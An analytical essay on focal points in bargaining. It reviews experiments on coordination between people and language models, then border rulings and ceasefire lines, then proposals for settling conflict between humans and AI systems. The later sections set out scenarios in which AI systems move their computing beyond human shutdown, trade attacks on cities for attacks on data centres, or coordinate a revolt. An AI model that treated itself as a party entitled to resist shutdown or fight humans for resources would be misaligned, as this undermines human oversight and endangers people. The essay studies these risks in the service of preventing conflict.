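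People and models had the same most common answer on only four of the twelve topics, where the answers were blue, rose, pizza and honesty. People favoured New York, Ford and the letter A, while models favoured Paris, Toyota and the letter E. Asked for a month, people most often chose November and models most often chose January. The people took the survey on 24 November, so they shared the date as a clue, which a model may not have.

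The experiment did not pair people with models, but the published lists of common answers suggest that a person and a model would have matched about 30 per cent of the time, almost as often as two people did. This estimate multiplies the share of people who gave each answer by the share of models that gave it, then adds up the results. The rate would have been about 79 per cent for flowers but only 12 per cent for athletes. Models did this well because their most common answer was often a popular second choice among people. They would have matched people 49 per cent of the time if they had always given the most common human answer.

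The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Most people and most models can name the same famous flower or colour, but the Nottingham lists often contained several options that could stand out for different reasons. Disputes over resources may resemble the Nottingham lists more closely, since they often offer more than one plausible clue.

### When both sides should choose differently

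Ballestero and colleagues also rewarded players for giving different answers, which is relevant to dividing something because each player has to take a different part. People then gave the same answer only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for different models and 27 per cent for copies of one model.

Copies of the same model could have given different answers more often. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 answers and choose one at random, copies gave the same answer only 12 per cent of the time. In the main experiment, the models often explained that they should avoid obvious answers, but copies that reasoned in the same way tended to arrive at the same obscure one.

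This similarity would matter in the demand game. Two sides that each independently demanded 0.55 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 0.45, fought with probability 4/9. Two copies of a model that demanded 0.55 just as often, but always made the same demand as each other, would fight with probability 2/3. They could avoid fighting by splitting equally, because two demands for half add up to the whole. To settle on a river that gives one side 0.42, they would have to demand different shares.

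Copies of the same recent model tend to make the same choices. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each player should be unpredictable. In one of the two roles, two copies playing ideally would choose the same action half the time. When the models reasoned first, copies in that role agreed at least 83 per cent of the time, with one exception. A randomising tool reduced agreement to about half for some models.

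AI models do not always choose the same answer. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal test, asked five reasoning models from different developers to match each other on 75 prompts. They did well on prompts such as "A capital in Europe," where they answered Paris, but worse on open-ended ones. GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt.

If there is no obvious answer at the start, a group of models may settle on several. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash repeatedly choose among ten letters, each playing only against three neighbours. Without any history, the model chose all ten letters about equally often. In tightly clustered networks, neighbours agreed on a letter, but different parts of the network kept different ones. An AI side with many members could likewise develop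 several local conventions, and humans would then find it harder to know which one to expect.

### When each side prefers a different outcome

People coordinate badly in the battle of the sexes, where each player prefers a different match. Many models do no better.

*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four models on all 144 basic games with two players and two options. Eighteen of these games have two equilibria, and in nine of them each equilibrium favours a different player. In games of this kind, three of the models coordinated in only 17 to 33 per cent of pairings. GPT-oss, which reasons before it answers, did so in 44 to 56 per cent, about the same as people, who coordinated in 47 to 53 per cent.

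Ferraz and colleagues could also predict from a model's internal activity which option the payoffs favoured for the model itself, but not which option the payoffs favoured for its opponent. The information about the opponent might still be present in a form that their method could not detect. But the result fits the models' poor coordination, since finding a focal point requires thinking about what the other player expects.

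Some newer models do much better when they play against themselves. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play seven types of game and told each that its partner was the same model. A score of 1 means the best joint result, 0 means what the players would get in the worst equilibrium that treats them alike, and −1 means the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1 or close to it in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the battle of the sexes.

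In one version of that game, a match gives one player 3 and the other 2, and each player averages 1.2 in the mixed equilibrium. A score of about 0.5 would mean the two copies matched about three quarters of the time. Several of the smaller models did far worse. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, close to the worst possible score, because copies that reason alike may both hold out for their favourite outcome or both give way.

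These results show that some models can settle a conflict of interest without communicating, at least with a copy of themselves. Coordinating with a person is different, because a model cannot predict a person's choice from what it would choose in the same position.

### Dividing disks with recorded human players

The Bargaining Table, a game used by Aharon and colleagues, is the experiment closest to a dispute over resources. It has the same nine-by-nine layout as the table games described earlier, but both players assign every disk to themselves or to the other player, without seeing the other's choices. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, nobody gets the disk, and both lose 20 per cent of its value.

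In one of the ten games, the board has five disks worth 12 points in total. If each disk goes to the nearer player, both get 6. If one player also claims a disk worth 3 that lies closer to the other, and the other still claims it, the first player ends up with 5.4 and the other with 2.4. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4. Any way of assigning all the disks is an equilibrium if both players expect it, so five disks give 32 equilibria.

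The researchers paired the model's choices with those university students had made in an earlier experiment. They compared the model with two fixed strategies, a "cooperative" one that assigns each disk to the nearer player and a "greedy" one that claims every disk. The table gives the total payoffs over the ten games when the human choices came from the second player.

| First player | First player's payoff | Human second player's payoff | Combined payoff | Value on which they disagreed |
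|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 | 36% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 | 30% |
| Cooperative strategy | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 | 26% |
| Greedy strategy | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 | 53% |

The last column can be calculated from the payoffs. When two players disagree about a disk, neither gets its value, and each loses a further 0.2 points for every point it is worth. Two greedy players would disagree about every disk and lose 20.8 points each, so the disks must have been worth 104 points in total. Each point's worth of disputed disks lowers the players' combined payoff by 1.4 points. With GPT-oss-120B, the combined payoff was 43.2 points below 104, so the players disagreed about disks worth roughly 31 points.

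GPT-oss-120B therefore reached more agreements with the recorded people than those people reached with each other, and both sides earned more. The results were similar when it took the second player's place. But it was less successful than a simple rule based on distance, so it may have followed the obvious division most of the time but not always.

The greedy strategy earned the most for the player who used it, at the other player's expense. If the other player gives up a disk worth 1 with probability *p*, claiming it earns an average of 1.2*p* − 0.2, and assigning it to the other player earns an average of −0.2*p*. Claiming is therefore better whenever *p* is more than one in seven. The students gave up nearly half of the total value, so claiming everything worked well against them. They had made their choices in advance and could not respond. Against a live opponent who also became greedy,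 the strategy would have lost 20.8 points.

GPT-oss-120B did not take this opportunity even when prompted to maximise its own payoff, and its average payoff fell slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3. This restraint is reassuring for anyone sharing with such a model, but it may reflect a failure to work out that greed would raise its payoff. A more capable model given the same instruction might work that out.

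The human player also earned more when paired with a larger model. With the plain prompt, the human averaged 32.0 points with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 with GPT-oss-20B. More reasoning made no consistent difference.

### How much models ask for and offer

Other experiments suggest that an equal split is as obvious to models as it is to people. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including a demand game over 100 tokens. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 tokens. Two players who each demand 40 avoid a conflict but leave 20 unclaimed. A person who demanded half from such a model would usually get it.

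The same models differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. How much a model demanded did not depend on how often it cooperated, so a model that demands a modest share may still break an agreement. People also cannot assume that a new model will behave like the one they are used to. Among the smallest OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent over several generations, while among Google's it rose from 8 to 57 per cent.

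Models that know an equal split is fair may offer one without considering whether the other side would reject a smaller share. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that only five of ten models offered more when the other player could reject the offer.

Similar results can come from different ways of bargaining. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible gain, and groups of language models up to 62 per cent. People proposed trades that looked fair but others often rejected. GPT-4o made more generous offers, and other copies usually accepted them.

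Players in this experiment traded only with their own kind. A group of copies may do well because each expects the others to be generous, but that expectation could be wrong when they trade with people. A person who expects tough bargaining might take a generous first offer as a sign that the model would concede more. Schelling described the same danger for a negotiator who drops from 50 per cent to 49.

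*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of fifteen comparisons between people and models, found a similar pattern. Models generally divide money more equally than people do and cooperate more, but do worse in the battle of the sexes game. The direction of these differences is better established than their size, because Teo could seldom extract the size from the abstracts and some of the studies had no human group of their own.

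### What the games leave out

The evidence suggests that training on human writing gives models many of the same focal points as people. They treat half as an obvious share and Paris as an obvious city, and a prompt can draw out knowledge of a particular culture. But some of this success may come from recalling famous examples. Schelling's New York puzzle and its answer, Grand Central, are probably in the training data, so a correct answer is little evidence of how models would handle a dispute that nobody has written about. Teo argues more generally that models reproduce textbook solutions to well-known games. An AI trained mainly by playing against copies of itself might share fewer human focal points.

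The games also involve little real conflict. The human players could earn money in some of the experiments, but the models only read about points or rewards. In the Bargaining Table, a player who disputes a disk can spoil it but cannot take it by force. Players never become stronger by winning, and they never divide control over an off-switch or over AI systems' freedom to improve themselves. People and models may agree easily about flowers and disks and still see no obvious way to divide that kind of control.

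A focal point between people and an AI depends on the expectations of both. An experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes, with an abstract in Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents*, suggests that people play differently against a language model. In the experiment's "beauty contest," players choose numbers, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasons far enough and expects the others to do the same, they all choose zero. People chose lower numbers, and chose zero more often, against language models than against other people.

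Such adjustments could cause a new kind of mismatch, in which each side adapts sensibly to the other but they still choose differently. Suppose a person and a model have to choose the same year from the Nottingham list. The model chooses 2000 because its partner is human, while the person chooses 1979 because they expect a machine to pick the only prime number.

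## Creating a focal point on purpose

When two parties have no obvious way to divide what they dispute, a third party may be able to give them one. Mediators and judges have long done this for governments, and ceasefire lines sometimes become the obvious division by accident. Proposals for doing this between humans and AI systems are more speculative, so most of the evidence comes from border disputes.

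### A mediator's proposal

In Schelling's puzzle about the lost $16, a mediator with no power over either side settled the matter by suggesting two round figures. In the demand game, such a suggestion has to convince each side that the other will probably follow it. Suppose that A and B each expect 0.4 from a war and that a mediator proposes an equal split. If both demand 0.5, each gets it. But if A demands 0.5 and B ignores the mediator and demands 0.55, they fight. A could safely demand 0.45 instead, so demanding half is worthwhile only if B is more likely than not to follow the mediator.

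The mediator therefore has to convince each side that the other will follow the proposal. A public announcement helps, because a private one leaves A wondering whether B heard the same figure. Having only one mediator also helps. If one mediator proposes 0.55 for A and another proposes 0.55 for B, each side can cite the proposal it prefers, and their demands clash as before.

Chile and Argentina tried both a court and a mediator in a dispute over three small islands in the Beagle Channel, near Cape Horn. In 1977 five international judges awarded the islands to Chile. Argentina declared the award void, and by December 1978 the two countries were close to war. They then turned to Pope John Paul II, who in December 1980 also proposed giving the islands to Chile, but with limited rights in the surrounding sea. Chile accepted, while Argentina's military government gave no clear answer. In 1984,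 after Argentina had lost the Falklands War and returned to civilian rule, the two countries signed a treaty similar to his proposal, and about four fifths of Argentine voters approved it in a referendum.

Both settlements gave Chile the islands, so the islands alone cannot explain why Argentina rejected one and accepted the other. The Vatican's proposal did more to calm Argentine fears about Chilean claims in the Atlantic, and it came from a mediator whom people in both countries respected. But the four-year delay suggests that Argentina also needed a government that was politically able to accept it.

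### The Eritrea–Ethiopia ruling of 2002

In arbitration, governments promise to accept a decision before they know what it will be. This can be easier than agreeing on a line because each side can still hope to win, though one of them may be badly disappointed.

Ethiopia and Eritrea made such a promise in the December 2000 agreement that ended their war. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission*, the commissioners applied the old colonial treaties but adjusted the line where the two governments' later conduct justified it. They issued a unanimous decision on 13 April 2002, and both governments announced that they fully accepted it.

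The two governments had accepted different things. Four days later, BBC News' *Controversy Over Horn Border Ruling* (2002) reported that both were claiming to have won Badme, the town where the war had started. Ethiopia's foreign minister said the commission had "unequivocally confirmed" that the town was Ethiopian. The decision was long and technical, and it was unclear about who had won Badme, the point the public in both countries cared about most.

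The commission had put Badme in Eritrea, and Ethiopia began to object to parts of the decision. Surveyors marked some of the eastern border in 2003 but could not start on the rest. In November 2006 the commission gave the two governments a year to agree on where the remaining pillars should go. They did not agree, so the commission declared its own list of locations binding. The border was now exact on paper, but Ethiopia went on governing Badme.

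The demand game suggests why the ruling had so little effect. A line settles a dispute only if each side expects the other to insist on it. Ethiopia already held the town and could reasonably expect that Eritrea would not start another war to get it back. Ethiopia drew criticism from abroad for refusing, but it lost no land. The ruling might have had more effect if other governments had penalized refusal, or if both armies had left the disputed places before the judges announced the line.

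Ethiopia's acceptance of the ruling in 2018 did not bring a lasting peace. The two countries broke off relations on 1 October 2026. In November, allAfrica's *Ethiopia-Eritrea Border Clashes Raise Fears of Regional War* (2026) reported new border fighting as Ethiopian troops pushed rebels from the Tigray region towards Eritrea. The conflict monitor ACLED, cited in The Rio Times' *Why Ethiopia and Eritrea Are Near War in 2026* (2026), found that Eritrean forces had left Badme in mid-October and retaken it a month later. Arab News' *Fears of an Ethiopian-Eritrean clash after renewed border tensions* (2026) reported that by the end of November the Ethiopian army had captured a town about 10 kilometres from Eritrean territory, although the prime minister denied planning an invasion.

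Ethiopia wants access to the Red Sea and accuses Eritrea of arming the Tigrayan rebels. These issues seem to matter more this time than the location of the border, and no boundary commission could have settled either of them. If the two sides avoid war, the ruling may not be the reason. In February, Crisis Group's *Ethiopia, Eritrea and Tigray* (2026) reported that all sides were holding back partly because they would lose so much in another conflict.

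### Ceasefire lines

A ceasefire line usually starts as the place where the armies happened to stop. It can become a focal point because both sides know where it is and have obeyed it for some time. India and Pakistan agreed on a ceasefire line in Kashmir in 1949, and after another war they replaced it with a similar one, the Line of Control, in 1972. Neither has accepted it as a border. Yet when Pakistani troops crossed it near Kargil in 1999, India fought to drive them back and ordered its own forces not to cross it.

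The same line also shows that leaving part of a boundary undefined can lead to conflict. The agreed map stopped at a point in the mountains, and the 1949 text said only that the line continued north from there to the glaciers. The negotiators probably saw no need to divide such high, cold terrain. In 1984 India occupied the Siachen Glacier, in the undefined area, and the Indian and Pakistani armies have faced each other there ever since.

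Unlike a judge's line, a ceasefire line rewards a side for advancing before the settlement. Zhou's suggestion that India and China keep what they held had the same drawback. In Korea, the armistice line followed the front at the end of the war, and the armies were still fighting over hills in July 1953, the month of the armistice.

### A territory for AI systems

Humans and AI systems have no front line on a map and no court that both accept. Goldstein suggests that humans could give AI systems a physical state, for example in Antarctica. A war could then be over that state's borders, which he thinks might keep it from becoming total. Antarctica suits this purpose because an island is a single unit and water is a conspicuous boundary, a point he takes from Schelling.

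An AI state would also give its inhabitants something to lose. Humans could spare its power stations if it spared theirs. Goldstein fears that this kind of exchange would otherwise be impossible.

The plan would first require humans to bargain with each other, because seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and a treaty has suspended those claims since 1961. The coastline would be an obvious border, but it would lack the institutions that make an old provincial boundary useful. The border would also matter only if AI systems depended on what lay behind it. If nine tenths of their computing power stayed in human countries, it would leave most of the dispute unsettled.

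Moving that computing power to Antarctica creates a different problem, because humans could no longer simply switch it off. If the move raised the AI side's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.7, the AI side would no longer accept half, as in the earlier example of a shift in power. Humans who foresaw this might refuse to hand over the territory, as Finland refused to give up its islands in 1939.

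A gradual handover might help. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts continuously, and that sudden shifts are more dangerous. Humans could therefore transfer a small area at a time and stop if the AI side broke the terms, but each transfer would make stopping harder to enforce.

### Civilian AIs and price lists

Goldstein also favours a clear distinction between civilian and military AI systems. If some systems only ran hospitals or schools, and humans could recognise them, both sides could agree to spare civilians. He adds that AI systems with physical or partly biological bodies might agree more easily to limit weapons, because the weapons would threaten them too.

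Armies already rely on a similar distinction when soldiers wear uniforms, and they stop trusting it when fighters dress as civilians. Software could switch between civilian and military roles much faster. A model that schedules surgeries in the morning could plan attacks in the afternoon, so inspectors would have to check what each system was doing, or developers would have to build civilian systems that could not fight. The AI side might also care little about losing civilian systems if it kept backup copies. Human civilians have no backups, so the exchange would then matter much more to the human side.

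Goldstein's third suggestion is to publish "price lists" that match losses on each side, such as a human city and a particular cluster of computers. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed the original version in 1955. As Anne-Marie Slaughter explains in her introduction to a later edition of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), Szilard thought the United States should announce which Soviet city it would destroy if the Soviet Union invaded a country under American protection. He accepted that the Soviet Union would probably destroy an American city of similar size in return, and the willingness to suffer this loss was part of the deterrent.

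Between humans and AI systems, a list would mainly help by setting an exchange rate between different kinds of loss. Suppose each side values its own losses 50% more than the other side does, and tries to repay them in full. An attack that destroys 1 unit then provokes a reply that destroys 1.5, and the fifth reply destroys about 7.6. If both sides had accepted beforehand that a certain data centre was worth a certain power station, they could stop after one reply.

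Publishing a penalty can also make an attack seem acceptable. If the AI side would gain 0.08 by destroying a city and lose only 0.05 from the listed penalty, it might attack. It could also move its most valuable systems out of a listed cluster first. And human leaders would have to tell the residents of a city that its destruction was part of the plan. According to Slaughter, Schelling rejected Szilard's list, and she argues that posting one would weaken the humanity that leaders with nuclear weapons need to preserve. Szilard later imagined a milder version, in which the attacker would give a city four weeks to evacuate so that its residents would survive and only property would be destroyed.

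In a memorandum, Szilard (1958) described a simpler limit that needed no exchange rate. He and a colonel named Leghorn proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each pledge to use atomic bombs only on territory that the enemy had invaded. If North Korean troops crossed into South Korea, for example, American forces could use atomic bombs against them there, but not against their bases in the North. Nobody would have to decide who the aggressor was, only who had crossed the pre-war border.

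Each government could make the pledge by itself, and Szilard thought each would have good reason to keep it as long as the other did. He also expected the pledge to favour defenders. But a defending country would be using atomic bombs on the land it was trying to save. A similar pledge between humans and AI systems might limit certain cyberattacks to computers that the other side had broken into. This would need a clear record of who controlled each computer before the war.

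### Ownership as the reference point

Property law could supply such a record. If AI systems had property and contract rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, ownership would be the obvious basis for dividing chips, power and land.

Goldstein also expects such rights to help by making trade possible. As it does between states, trade would give both sides more to lose in a war, which would widen the bargaining range. If two evenly matched sides would together lose 0.3 of the pie in a war instead of 0.2, the lowest share that either would accept falls from 0.4 to 0.35.

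The rights alone would not give AI systems an acceptable share. Suppose AI systems begin with 5 per cent of everything and a 5 per cent chance of winning a war. If a war would destroy a fifth of the total, they would expect only 4 per cent from fighting, so their property is enough. But if their chance of winning quickly rises to 50 per cent, they would expect 40 per cent. If their share grew by 3 percentage points each year, they would need almost twelve years to own that much, or ten if trade had lowered what they expected from war to 35 per cent. Until then, the legal division would be obvious to both sides, but AI systems would not accept it because they would expect more from fighting.

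This suggests granting rights early, while AI systems are weak, so that their wealth has time to grow with their power. But AI systems could spend that wealth on computing power and become more powerful, so people who want to keep them weak may object to the rights. Those people could try to cap what AI systems own, but for the rights to work as a settlement, the cap would have to stay above what the systems could expect to get from a war.

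Courts pose another difficulty because human judges would decide most disputes between humans and AI systems, and an AI side that expected to lose every case would have little reason to respect the rulings. Even a side that helps choose the judges may reject a ruling, as Ethiopia did when it refused to give up Badme.

### Training AI systems to bargain impartially

The remaining proposals change how the parties bargain instead of giving them a particular line. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions writing strong norms of impartiality into an auditable model spec, a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. An impartial system would ask for no more than it would grant to someone else in its position. If the other side could check that it followed this norm, each would know roughly what the other would demand.

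Writing the norm down is easier than making an AI follow it. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a trained system may have no explicit rule for bargaining that developers could compare or edit. They would instead have to coordinate on how they train their systems, for example by using similar rewards and practice opponents. Even then, two systems could learn different rules because of random differences at the start of training. Developers might also install the same bargaining module from a third party, or build a single system together.

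Some of the experiments are encouraging. Stastny and colleagues trained flexible agents that did much better against partners with a different idea of fairness, and a prompt about local culture helped language models match human choices. But impartial parties can still disagree about whether to equalise shares or maximise the total, and a stubborn opponent can exploit a system that it knows will compromise.

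A norm for AI systems also covers only one side of a dispute with humans. An AI could not inspect a human government the way auditors might inspect a model. At best, humans could let an AI negotiate for them under the same published norm and promise to accept the result.

### Making failure less destructive

When nothing can guarantee agreement, the parties can still try to make failure less harmful. The same post lists "safe Pareto improvements" among the most promising ways to reduce conflict between AI systems. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2021. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if this holds however the bargaining would have gone, so the parties can accept it without first agreeing on who is likely to win.

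Suppose A and B leave the earlier demand game to two AI agents, which each demand 0.55 with probability 2/3 and 0.45 otherwise. Before the bargaining starts, A and B tell their agents to make the demands they would have made anyway, but to replace the war with a milder punishment if the demands clash. This punishment leaves each side with 0.44 instead of 0.40. The table gives A's payoff first.

| Demands of A and B | Probability | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
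|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 4/9 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.44 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 2/9 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 2/9 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 1/9 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Neither side does worse in any row, and both do better in the first. Each side's average rises from 0.45 to about 0.468. The agreement does not make a clash less likely or change the terms of any deal the agents would have reached.

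The instruction to keep making the same demands is essential. If the agents learned only that the punishment for failure was now milder, they would demand more. In the new mixed equilibrium, each would demand 0.55 about 91 per cent of the time, and they would clash in 83 per cent of cases instead of 44. The average payoff would fall back to 0.45, so they would gain nothing from the milder punishment.

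A surrogate goal is one way to keep an agent's behaviour the same. Developers might train an AI to mind losing a worthless digital token as much as it minds losing a data centre. An opponent could then threaten the token and get the same concessions as before, but carrying out the threat would destroy nothing of value. Another way is to give the agent a second set of instructions, separate from its original demands, that takes effect only if those demands are incompatible with the opponent's.

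Each side would be tempted to cheat. If B's agent followed the agreement, A could secretly tell its own agent to demand 0.55 every time, which would raise A's average to 0.477 and lower B's to 0.443. The parties therefore need some way to inspect each other's agents. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* expresses hope that interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside an AI, might provide one. Humans could again benefit only if they let an AI bargain for them and the other side could examine that AI.

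A and B must also divide what they save. A clash now destroys 0.12 of the pie instead of 0.20, and they could share the extra 0.08 in many ways. An equal division is obvious here because they are evenly matched, and they have less to argue about than before. If they still cannot agree on how to divide it, they are no worse off than without the plan.

### Who chooses, and who else benefits

Most of these proposals require someone to choose a line, a price or a norm, and each choice favours one side. The parties therefore have to bargain over the focal point, just as they did over rules of fairness. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this problem is easier to overcome if the parties choose early, before they know who will benefit. Suppose one rule would give the stronger side 0.55 and the weaker side 0.45, and another would do the reverse. If each party thinks it is equally likely to end up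 stronger or weaker, it expects 0.5 from either rule and cares only that everyone uses the same one.

The article quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who observed in 1989 that negotiators who know exactly which deals are possible turn at once to tactics for getting the best one. Those who do not know have to explore together, and they may miss the best deal but are less likely to end in a stalemate. The Center on Long-Term Risk applies this to today's AI companies, who can hardly predict which bargaining rule would favour their future systems.

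A border or rule chosen early, even if it suits both sides at the time, may fall outside the bargaining range once AI systems become stronger. Future AI systems would also have had no part in choosing it, so they might regard it as only a human demand.

When one party is clearly ahead, it may be able to choose the focal point alone. If one developer publishes its bargaining rule first, a later developer does better to adopt a compatible rule than to risk a conflict. In a close race, both may fix incompatible rules before either sees the other's. They may also hold out over several generations of AI, each hoping the other will adapt.

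A focal point that humans create for dealing with AI systems might also help those systems cooperate against humans. Goldstein recalls Schelling's example of twenty men who could overpower one man with six bullets if they all attacked together, but who fail if they cannot coordinate. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems with varied designs and loyalties to different countries, so that they struggle to act together. This conflicts with his other suggestions, because a common territory or a published list of rights would give every AI system the same signal to act on, such as a human army crossing the border or a government seizing one AI's property.

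That signal could also protect the settlement. Humans are more likely to respect a border if they expect every AI system to defend it, and an AI side that can coordinate is better able to keep its own members within agreed limits. In the earlier example of ten independent groups, each kept to a limit with probability 0.9, so all ten did so only 35 per cent of the time. A norm that raised each group's probability to 0.99 would mean that all ten kept to the limit about 90 per cent of the time. But if the same norm also gave each group a 0.99 probability of answering a call to revolt, all ten would answer it about 90 per cent of the time.
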